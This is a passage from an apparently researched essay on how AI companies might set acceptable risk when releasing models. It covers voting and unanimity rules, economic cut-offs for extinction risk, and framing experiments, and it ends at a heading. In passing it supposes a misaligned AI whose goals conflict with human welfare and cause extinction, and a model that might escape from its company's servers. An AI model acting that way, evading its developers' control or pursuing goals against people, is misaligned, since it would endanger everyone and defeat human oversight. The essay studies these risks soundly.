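Holding back ranks first on one scale and last on the other. No choice that Anna, Bruno or Clara could make would show which scale is right, because people's choices show only how they weigh their own gains against their own losses. Somebody has to judge how much Clara's loss matters compared with Anna's gain, which economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility. People make such comparisons all the time. For example, hardly anyone doubts that a week without hospital records is worse for a patient awaiting surgery than a week without automated bookkeeping is for Anna. But the decision in this example depends on the exact ratio, and a company with revenue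 at stake is a poor judge of that.

Even with agreed weights, a sum lets many small gains outweigh a grave loss to one person. If a million customers each gain one point, their total gain is 20 times Clara's loss of 50,000. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so the company would first have to agree on them with David, who believes full release carries a 10% chance of an incident.

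### Voting

A vote doesn't need a common scale because it uses only each person's ranking of the options. Anna ranks full release first, limited release second and holding back last. Bruno ranks limited release first and full release last, while Clara ranks holding back first and full release last. Limited release therefore beats either alternative by two votes to one.

If Grace takes Clara's place, the majority's preferences form a circle. Grace thinks that a release to vetted businesses would give large firms an unfair advantage, so she likes holding back best, then full release, then limited release. Full release now beats limited release with the votes of Anna and Grace, limited release beats holding back with the votes of Anna and Bruno, and holding back beats full release with the votes of Bruno and Grace. If the company holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner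 and the third, it can get any result by choosing which pair comes first.

Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a cleverer way of counting doesn't solve the problem. If a rule can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then it always copies the ranking of one particular person, a dictator. Most voting systems give up the condition about pairs, so adding or dropping an option that can't win may change which option wins. A developer who draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

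One way to avoid voting cycles is to vote on options that run along a line from cautious to bold, where each person likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Majority preferences then can't form a cycle, and the favourite of the median person, the one in the middle, beats every other option. Preferences about a numerical risk threshold plausibly fit this pattern. The median of the three limits is Bruno's 0.4%. Anna could raise their average from about 1.5% to her own 4% by claiming a limit of 11.5%, but she couldn't change the median by exaggerating.

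Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest medians for this reason, to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. They apply social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions, to the control of AI. In their formal model, an AI system is a function f that takes an input X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and produces an output Y:

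f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

In one example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each of eight institutions wants to be featured prominently. The developer doesn't count as a stakeholder in this model because it defines f.

Researchers can use the model to test an AI system against conditions that theorists devised for voting rules. One condition, participation, requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating her preferences than by staying silent. Another requires that the system not produce an output if everyone prefers another available one. Bachmann and colleagues are less sure about the condition that a system treat all stakeholders equally, because a system that ignores everyone meets it and because people whom a system affects more may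 deserve more say. Since AI outputs vary by chance, Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system breaks a condition. For example, a tester could run the system with and without the stakeholders' input and check whether the stakeholders prefer the output produced without it.

Bachmann and colleagues treat release as a decision to authorise a particular use. A stakeholder approves a system if it meets her minimum requirements, such as sufficiently low bias in software that filters job applications. Before development starts, the group would vote for a small set of measures and then set a threshold for each, possibly by taking the median of members' proposals. They know of no method that chooses the measures and thresholds together. They also expect that the group may have to decide, once the system exists, whether it meets the requirements. The proposal is conceptual, and they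 have not tested it with real stakeholders.

Under the median, Clara would have to live with five times the risk she accepts. If she is a hospital patient who cannot opt out, she will take little comfort in the procedure being hard to manipulate.

### Requiring everyone's approval

Requiring unanimous approval would protect Clara. It also avoids comparing utility between people, because each person's expected utility only has to meet her own acceptability threshold. Choo and colleagues study this rule because failing a single critical check is often enough to stop a high-stakes release. They suggest that a stakeholder will often base her threshold on what the company would otherwise deploy, such as the current system or a cautious baseline.

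The outcome depends heavily on that baseline. If Clara compares every proposal with holding back, she rejects both kinds of release, and the company holds the agent back. But if the agent is already on sale and stakeholders compare proposals with the current product, Anna can veto any new restriction. Requiring everyone's consent to a change protects whatever is already in place, including a product most people consider too dangerous.

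Mixing the options can sometimes break a deadlock. Suppose there are m options, and x₁ to xₘ are their probabilities in a lottery, which add up to 1. Stakeholder i has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and an acceptability threshold τᵢ. She accepts the lottery if its expected utility to her, written uᵢ·x, is at least τᵢ. Choo and colleagues give an example with three options and three stakeholders:

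| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Mixture of 25%, 60% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, because stakeholder 2 rejects option 1, stakeholder 3 rejects option 2, and stakeholder 1 rejects option 3. All three accept the mixture in the last column. Its value to stakeholder 1 is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64. The mixture works because stakeholder 3 has a low threshold and needs only a one-in-eight chance of the option she likes. Mixing may not help when stakeholders demand more. For example, if two stakeholders each insist on a probability of at least 60% for a different option, no mixture can satisfy both, because the probabilities would have to add up to at least 120%.

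### Finding the mixture from yes-or-no answers

In practice, stakeholders don't provide a table of their utilities. Choo and colleagues assume that an interviewer can only propose a mixture to a stakeholder and hear whether she accepts it. The interviewer must either find a mixture that everyone accepts or prove that none exists.

The paper's procedure for learning one person's rule is called LearnHyperplane. Stakeholder 1 is the person from the earlier example, who accepts options 1 and 2 and rejects option 3. The interviewer mixes option 3 with option 1 and looks for the turning point, which is the smallest share of option 1 that the stakeholder will accept. The stakeholder accepts a share of one half but rejects one quarter and three-eighths. Each answer halves the remaining interval, and after eight questions the turning point must lie between 0.496 and 0.5. All utilities and thresholds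 in the example are multiples of 0.1, so the turning point must be a fraction with a denominator of 10 or less, and 1/2 is the only such fraction in the interval. The same search between options 3 and 2 gives a turning point of 1.

Each accepted option gets a weight of one divided by its turning point, which is 1/0.5 = 2 for option 1 and 1/1 = 1 for option 2. Option 3 gets zero. This gives the earlier rule, 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Someone who knew her utilities would get the same rule by substituting 1 − x₁ − x₂ for x₃ in x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.2x₃ ≥ 0.6. The interviewer needs 19 questions, three about the single options and eight for each turning point.

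Learning all three rules this way would take 57 questions, after which a standard calculation finds a mixture that satisfies them all. Choo and colleagues save questions by learning a person's rule only after she has rejected a proposal. The interviewer always proposes the mixture with the largest share of option 1 that the rules learned so far allow. In the example the search goes like this:

1. The interviewer proposes option 1 alone. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 2 rejects it, so the interviewer learns stakeholder 2's rule, which is 1.6x₂ + 0.6x₃ ≥ 1.
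2. The next proposal is 37.5% option 1 and 62.5% option 2. Stakeholder 1 accepts and stakeholder 3 rejects it. Her rule turns out to be that option 3 must have at least 12.5%.
3. The third proposal is 29.7% option 1, 57.8% option 2 and 12.5% option 3. Stakeholder 1 accepts again, and the search is over.

It takes 43 questions, and the interviewer never learns stakeholder 1's rule because she never objects. However, this mixture gives stakeholders 2 and 3 exactly their minimums, 0.7 and 0.3.

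### How many questions it takes

Choo and colleagues express the number of questions needed in terms of the number of stakeholders n, the number of options m and the precision ε, which is 0.1 in the example. O(…) means that the number of questions grows no faster than the quantity in brackets, apart from a constant factor. Learning one person's rule takes O(m log(1/ε)) questions, and learning everyone's takes n times as many. The search that waits for objections takes O(n² + nm log(1/ε)) questions in the worst case. The n² term arises because the interviewer takes each new proposal back to everyone whose rule they haven't learned.

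With 1,000 stakeholders, three options and a precision of 0.1, learning every rule takes up to 19,000 questions. If the interviewer instead waits for objections and has to learn the rules of only two objectors, she needs about 3,000 questions at most. If she had to learn all 1,000 rules this way, the repeated proposals alone could take 500,500 questions. Waiting for objections therefore takes fewer questions when a few demanding stakeholders determine the outcome, which seems likely when many people hold similar views, but it can also take far more.

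A randomised version reduces the number of rules to learn in very large groups. The interviewer learns the rules of a random sample, finds a mixture that suits everyone in it and proposes that mixture to the whole group. Anyone who rejects it becomes twice as likely to enter the next sample. This works because a few people, never more than the number of options, are enough to determine the outcome. The expected number of questions is O(nm log n + min{n, m³ log n} · m log(1/ε)). With three options, each sample contains 64 draws. For 1,000 people, the constants in the proof allow about 32 rounds, which is enough to learn every rule, so the guarantee doesn't help at that size. For a million people, the interviewer would learn only about 4,000 rules on average if an acceptable mixture exists, but everyone would still have to answer a yes-or-no question in each of about sixty rounds.

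Any method must ask everyone at least once before declaring a mixture acceptable to all, since a person who was never asked might reject everything. Finer probability steps also require more questions. With three options and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 36 mixtures that include all three options, and Choo and colleagues construct cases in which only one of them is acceptable to everyone. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so finding that mixture takes at least six questions. In general, any method that is always correct needs at least on the order of (n − min{n, m}) + (min{n, m} − 1) log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. Even a single stakeholder can require m questions, because she might accept only one option, on its own, and the interviewer might try it last.

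Some rounding is unavoidable. If thresholds could be any number, one stakeholder might demand a share of at least 0.37194… for an option and another a share of at most exactly that, and no finite series of questions would be sure to find that number. But a precision of 0.1 is far too coarse for serious incidents. Clara's utility for limited release, for example, was 0.9992, which needs four decimal places. That raises the number of questions per turning point only from 8 to 28, but by the last question the interviewer is trying to locate Clara's turning point within an interval narrower than one hundred-millionth. No one can answer such a question, so the intermediate outcomes that help with the standard gamble would be needed here too.

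Advice about who is likely to object can save many questions. For example, a company may know from earlier reviews that its security team usually objects first. If the interviewer follows a predicted order and has to learn R rules along the way, the search needs O((n + m log(1/ε)) · R) questions. With a perfect prediction R is 1, and 1,000 stakeholders need at most about 2,000 questions instead of up to 19,000. A good guess at the final mixture helps even more, since the search ends after n questions if everybody accepts it. If someone rejects it, the interviewer can start looking for that person's turning points near the guess. Bad advice never leads to a wrong result, and it worsens the worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor. Even with good advice, the company still has to ask the people it expects to agree.

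### When no mixture passes

If the search fails, the interviewer can name a small group of stakeholders whose thresholds conflict, again no larger than the number of options. With three options, the company would learn which one, two or three people stand in the way of agreement, even if it had consulted thousands. It could then add a safeguard or design a new option with their requirements in mind.

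Choo and colleagues prove that finding the mixture that the most people accept is NP-hard, even when everyone's utilities and thresholds are known. No known method is fast in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof shows that such a method would also solve a notoriously difficult problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k people who all know each other. They create one option for each person in the network. Some stakeholders accept a mixture only if a given option's probability is at most 1/k, and others only if it is at least 1/k. For every pair of people who know each other, another stakeholder accepts only if that pair's options have a combined probability of at least 2/k. The number of approvals reaches a certain target only if the probability is split equally among the options for k people who all know each other.

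Choo and colleagues treat this result as further support for unanimity as a starting point, but the support is weak when there are few options. With three options, every mixture is a point in a triangle, and each stakeholder's rule is a line that separates the mixtures they accept from those they reject. At least one of the mixtures with the most approvals lies where two lines cross, counting the triangle's edges as lines. For 1,000 stakeholders, that leaves about half a million points, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. A company choosing among three kinds of release therefore can't use computational difficulty as a reason to require unanimity, and whether it should overrule the people who still object is a moral question.

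### Mistaken and dishonest answers

The guarantees assume that every answer is correct, and Choo and colleagues leave noisy answers to future work. In their example, the interviewer asks stakeholder 2 about an even mixture of options 1 and 2. She should reject it, because it is worth 0.6 to her and her threshold is 0.7. Suppose she accepts it by mistake and answers everything else correctly. The interviewer then tests only smaller shares of option 2 and concludes that she starts accepting at a share of 0.5 instead of 0.625. The interviewer ends up declaring a mixture acceptable to everyone even though it is worth only 0.62 to her. The error goes unnoticed because the interviewer doesn't put new proposals to people whose rules have already been learned.

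The obvious remedy is to go back and ask everyone about the final mixture, which takes three questions here. The interviewer can also repeat questions close to a turning point, where mistakes are most likely, and look for a mixture that exceeds every threshold with some slack, although no mixture in this example exceeds all three by more than about 0.03.

Dishonest answers are harder to handle, and Choo and colleagues deliberately set them aside. When people have a veto, they can gain by overstating their thresholds. Suppose the interviewer records answers to the nearest hundredth, and stakeholder 3 claims a threshold of 0.38 instead of her true 0.30. The search now gives her favourite option 22.5% instead of 12.5%, and her expected utility rises from 0.30 to 0.38. If she claims 0.40, however, no mixture passes and she gets nothing. The same happens if she claims 0.38 and stakeholder 2 claims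 0.71 instead of 0.70. Each of them gains from a small exaggeration if the others are honest, but their combined exaggerations can prevent an agreement that would have suited everyone.

Other rules have this problem too. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure with at least three possible outcomes is either a dictatorship or sometimes gives people a reason to base their answers on what they expect others to do. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the version for ranked voting. In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to procedures that use chance. If a rule works from rankings, treats everyone alike and never picks an option that everybody ranks below another, it can ensure that nobody gains by answering dishonestly only by drawing one person's ballot at random and following it. With Anna, Bruno and Clara, full release, limited release and holding back would each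 have a one-in-three chance. Clara could answer honestly, but she would lose the protection of the veto.

Gibbard's results still allow some ways of getting honest answers. If the company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, there are only two outcomes, and a stakeholder with a veto can do no better than answer honestly. But then the company alone decides what to propose, and it may miss a mixture that everyone would have accepted. Taking the median avoids the incentive to misreport because Gibbard's theorem covers procedures that must work for any preferences, whereas preferences about a single risk threshold usually have one peak. A company could also ask for thresholds before anyone knows the options. Bachmann and colleagues want the group to fix its requirements at the start of development, which would make it harder to tailor a threshold to a particular proposal. Some people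 will tell the truth anyway, especially if they have to explain their thresholds to the others in a discussion.

### A share of the traffic and a share of the risk

Choo and colleagues suggest that a company could implement a mixture by routing some of its traffic to each model. However, they treat the shares as probabilities in their mathematics, so a 10% share for a risky model means a 10% chance that the company deploys it and a 90% chance that it deploys something else. That would be accurate if the company drew lots once to choose a model, but a company that splits its traffic runs all the models at the same time.

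The difference matters little when the risk is small. Suppose the risky model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year if it handles all requests, and every request carries the same tiny, independent risk. With a tenth of the traffic, the chance is about 0.2%, which matches the assumption that risk is proportional to traffic. But if the chance with all the traffic were 90%, the chance with a tenth of it would be 21%, rather than 9%.

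Deliberate misuse is more troubling because an attacker can keep trying. If one request in ten goes to the risky model, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of reaching it at least once. The model's share of customer traffic also has little effect on the risk that someone will steal it or that it will escape from the company's servers. The benefits, however, shrink roughly in proportion to the traffic. A stakeholder who accepts a 10% share because she thinks it removes nine-tenths of the danger may therefore be giving up most of the benefit for very little safety.

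Drawing lots once would make the mathematics correct, but in the example it would create a 25% chance that option 1 is fully deployed, an outcome stakeholder 2 finds unacceptable. Even if she accepted that chance beforehand, she might still object after the draw. A company would probably also struggle to justify to the victims of an incident that it had chosen the dangerous model by lottery.

A more promising reply is to treat each way of splitting the traffic as a separate option with its own risk estimate. Stakeholders could then approve or reject a 10% split directly. The interviewer would have to ask more questions than LearnHyperplane does, because a person's answers about 0% and 100% would no longer determine what she thinks of 10%. For a handful of realistic splits, the extra questions seem worthwhile.

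### Who gets a veto

Adding a stakeholder can shrink the set of mixtures that everyone accepts, but never enlarge it. Without stakeholder 3, the example would have ended at the second proposal, with no share for option 3. If Felix, who refuses any chance of human extinction, has a veto, he may block every option, including holding back. A developer who wants a release therefore has a reason to consult few people, and opponents have a reason to bring in someone like Felix.

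Neither model includes a rule for deciding who belongs on the list of stakeholders. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected, often the public at large, but leave open how to identify these people and how much weight each should get. They want these questions settled democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They also suggest that civil society groups or regulators could represent the public. But a patients' association with one veto would first have to combine its own members' limits, and would face the same choice between adding, voting and unanimity.

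Unanimity does have one advantage here, which is that the company can't outweigh the patients by consulting more customers, as it could under a sum or a vote. One patient has as much power as a thousand with the same threshold, and no number of satisfied customers can outvote her.

A company could also limit each veto to one subject, so that the security team can stop a release over break-ins but not over its price. Veto power could instead be proportional to a group's size, which Bachmann and colleagues mention as a way to rule out undesirable model designs. Under the standard version, the share of options a group can block is somewhat smaller than its share of the people. With three people and three options, Clara could block nothing alone, but she and Bruno together could block full release.

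## Economic models of how much catastrophic risk is worth accepting

Economists can calculate a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe without asking anyone about AI. They start from a few numbers that describe how people trade off money, time and safety in ordinary life, and work out the chance of human extinction at which a well-meaning planner would be indifferent between developing a technology and doing without it. The planner adds up everyone's utilities. Most of these models assume that people are identical, which avoids the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's.

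### Three numbers from ordinary life

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money that a group of people would trade for one expected death among them. Researchers estimate it by scaling up what people spend on safety or, as in the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 risk, the extra pay for which workers accept a small chance of death. US agencies use $10 million or more when they write safety rules, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

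The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if the coefficient is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2 and an eighth as much if it is 3. The coefficient can be estimated from a person's certainty equivalent, the smallest sure amount they would accept in place of a gamble. Suppose a coin toss will fix Emma's yearly spending at either $40,000 or $80,000. If her certainty equivalent is about $56,600, her coefficient is 1, and if it is about $53,300, her coefficient is 2. Economists more often infer the coefficient from how people save, invest or work.

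The discount rate is the percentage by which well-being counts for less each year it is delayed. At 3%, a good year 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. Interest rates and savings show how impatient people are about their own future, but whether a planner should discount the lives of people not yet born is an ethical question.

### Jones's cut-off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares two futures. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off probability δ that everyone dies as soon as the technology arrives. Being dead has a utility of zero. If U stands for total welfare, the planner goes ahead when (1 − δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), so the highest acceptable risk is

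δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI).

To calculate U, Jones needs to know how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. He spreads the $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes. If today's consumption is set to 1 and risk aversion is 2, the utility of a year with consumption c is a constant minus 1/c. The constant has to be 7 for a year of life to be worth six years' consumption. A year of life today then has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

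Jones discounts at 1% a year, net of births, and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so future years lose value at 2% a year in total. A utility of 7 forever is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The part subtracted from it shrinks as consumption grows at rate g, and comes to 1/(0.02 + g):

- Without AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- With AI: 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

The cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. With logarithmic utility (a coefficient of 1), the two totals are 350 and 550, and the cut-off is about 36%. Jones reports 35% because he uses a coefficient of 1.01.

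| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The cut-off falls so steeply because sharper curvature caps how good life can get. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 8.3, and another tenfold rise brings it to 10.6. With a coefficient of 2, the same increases bring it to 6.9 and then 6.99. In either case, extinction would eliminate at least 6 units of utility a year. Even infinite wealth is therefore worth a risk of only 7.1% if the coefficient is 2, whereas with logarithmic utility it would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing, which is a fair reason to doubt logarithmic utility when the stakes are this high.

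In a simpler version of the model, the planner decides how long to keep using an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk (here 10) exceeds the value of a life-year, which starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, the planner continues for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the ratio is 5 and the planner never starts. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the comparison shows that a small error in the estimated risk can change the planner's choice from decades of use to no use at all.

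### When AI also lengthens life

The last column of the table assumes that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling that limits the value of extra wealth. With a coefficient of 2, a utility of 7 a year is worth 7/0.015 = 467 instead of 350, and the cut-off rises from 4.9% to 29%. Faster growth adds little here, because halving mortality with growth still at 2% would give a cut-off of about 26%.

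An interviewer who asks people how much risk they would accept for "the benefits of AI" therefore has to say whether those benefits include another century of life. Jones assumes the longer lives and does not forecast them, so a planner who doubts them would use the first column.

### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that explosive growth is possible only if such an AI also takes over high-level decisions, since slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold the economy back. In their model, everyone dies if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare.

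In the baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner then develops the technology only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With the same growth and discounting, the limit is 45% under logarithmic utility and about 1 in 87,000 with risk aversion of 2. If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner develops the technology only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption, she never develops it.

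Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit is far below Jones's limits, even though it assumes milder risk aversion (a coefficient of 1.5 rather than 2), because their model places a much higher value on life. Instead of using the value of a statistical life, they treat death as no worse than living at a bare subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. A worker with those preferences would want roughly $69,000 to take on a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, whereas a value of $10 million per life implies $1,000. Replacing 430 with 6 and keeping everything else in the baseline would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. People's behaviour suggests they value life far less than the model assumes, so the 0.28% figure is a poor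 guide to the risk they would accept.

### Paying to reduce the risk

If nobody can halt development, the planner can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner consider a 1% risk of immediate extinction, followed by a 1% risk that an initially well-behaved AI causes extinction 50 years later because it cannot correct its goals. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks. This result assumes logarithmic utility, which makes people relatively tolerant of risk. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, the planner would give up 25%.

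This finding is more robust than the 0.28% limit. With logarithmic utility, their assumptions make a life-year worth about 11 years' consumption, which is much closer to Jones's 6. In the least favourable case they consider, removing only the immediate 1% risk is worth about 11% of consumption a year, and Jones's figure would lower that to about 7%.

However, these are prices for removing the risk completely, which no available spending can do. Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much society should spend. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of it avoidable, and supposes that spending a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy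 is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Jones finds that spending at least 1% a year is justified in most of the cases he tries, even if future generations are given no weight. But nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, and if it achieves little, the best amount can be zero.

### Whose gains and whose lives

A model with one representative person cannot show that some people gain from AI while others only bear the risk. In Jones's model with a coefficient of 2, the cut-off is 10% for someone who consumes half the average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average, because an extra dollar is worth more to the poorer person. These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If AI speeds up growth for only half the population, a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a risk of up to 2.5%. The other half gain nothing and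 have no reason to accept any risk, so the planner's approval cannot substitute for theirs.

The actual decision may also fall to a few people. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders or the heads of AI companies to make it, and think their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take such a gamble. Competition can push them to accept even more risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In that situation, a company's decision to continue doesn't show that it considers the risk worth taking.

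Wage data are a weak basis for valuing life when everyone could die. A roofer who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk chose the job, will almost certainly survive the year, and expects his family and town to carry on if he dies. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would consider extinction worse. An error in the value of life has a limited effect on his cut-off, which would fall from 4.9% to 2.6% if a life-year were worth 12 years' consumption instead of 6. The choice of risk aversion matters more, but researchers also take that number from everyday decisions about money and apply it to extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this "uncharted territory".

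Counting future generations can greatly lower or raise the acceptable risk. If the planner barely discounts the future and AI doesn't lengthen life, Jones's cut-off falls towards zero, because a very long future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the same low discount rate raises the cut-off above 90%, because all future generations would also live longer.

Some critics object to how these models describe the outcomes of AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that consumption and survival alone leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that this research assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. If it might not, the planner should apply her cut-off to the chance of extinction, which is smaller than the chance of building such an AI.

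### If the alternative is not safe, or not final

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway. In his simplest case, success would cut mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, launching superintelligence would then lengthen expected life even at a 97% risk of extinction. For someone with 40 years left, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

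That arithmetic values the thousandth year as much as the next one. Jones's model, with its 1% discount rate and a coefficient of 2, gives a cut-off of about 50% for the same lifespan. Bostrom's fuller models do include discounting and diminishing returns to extra life, and under many assumptions the best policy is to move fast and then pause briefly before launch. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, criticises the exclusive focus on people alive today. Bostrom cautions, in his online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

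Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether doing without new technology is safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous stage and making society rich enough to pay for more safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. But they accept, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises the danger from new experiments if that danger increases more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. In response to the general argument that technology can reduce risk, Growiec and Prettner argue that the risks AI might remove are far smaller than those it could add.

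A planner may be able to reduce the risk by waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models along the original path. Because computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. In one scenario, this kind of policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs are the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan deliberately does not combine risk and lost services into a single number. The remaining 8% would be too high for Jones's planner with a coefficient of 2, unless AI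 also lengthened life.

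## Experiments on whether stated risk preferences can be trusted

Economists infer the coefficient of relative risk aversion from people's choices, much as an interviewer infers Emma's 3% limit from her answers to a standard gamble. Both inferences assume that people would choose the same way if someone asked the question differently. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption for more than fifty years, often with students and small sums of money, and it frequently fails.

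### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students in the United States and Canada a questionnaire about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with nobody saved otherwise. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two options, described by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

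Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. Some critics reply that "200 people will be saved" can be read as "at least 200", so the two descriptions are not quite equivalent. But wording also affects preferences when the options leave less to interpretation. In an unpublished study they describe, a vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it less when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. An AI company could similarly describe a safeguard as stopping half of all break-ins or as stopping every break-in by one of two equally likely routes. The second description would probably win more approval for the same release.

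Asking about risks one at a time can also lead people to accept a combination they would reject as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at the same time. Most (84%) took a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most (87%) took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. A panel that sets limits for break-ins and data leaks in separate sessions could make the same mistake.

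### Choosing and pricing

One person can also contradict herself within a single session. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered this with pairs of bets. In an example from *Evaluation Scale or Output Format*, one bet offers a 28-in-36 chance of winning $10 and the other a 3-in-36 chance of winning $100. The bets are worth $7.78 and $8.33 on average. Most people choose the first, but when asked to price each bet, most of them then ask for more money for the second. With suitably designed bets, such preference reversals can occur more than half the time, according to *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*.

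A common explanation is that people focus more on the dollar amounts when asked for a price and more on the chance of winning when asked to choose. The same could happen with two AI releases, one very likely to bring a modest benefit and the other with a small chance of a medical breakthrough. Stakeholders might vote for the first but say they would pay more for the second. A company could then pick the method that favours the release it wants, without misreporting the results.

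### Probability questions and certainty questions

The standard gamble and the certainty equivalent should give the same utility for the same outcome. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (Hershey and Schoemaker, 1985) tested this in four experiments. Each participant answered one type of question and later a linked question of the other type, designed so that a consistent person's second answer would match the value supplied in the first question. The standard gamble gave systematically higher utilities than the certainty equivalent.

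In her certainty question, Emma judged an incident-free release to 4,000 customers to be as good as a full release with a 3% chance of an incident. If the interviewer later keeps the limited release at 4,000 customers and asks what chance of an incident would make the full release equally good, she should say 3%. The usual finding suggests she would give a lower figure, such as 1.5%.

Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, is a more promising explanation than overweighting small probabilities. According to Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a guaranteed outcome in a probability question becomes a reference point. Emma thinks of the 4,000 customers as already served, so an incident looks like losing something she had. In the certainty question nothing is guaranteed, and she compares two possible gains. Overweighting small probabilities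 cannot explain the inconsistency on its own, because Emma would overweight the same 3% in both questions. Hershey and Schoemaker designed their test so that a person who distorts probabilities in a fixed way would still pass.

### Correcting a standard gamble

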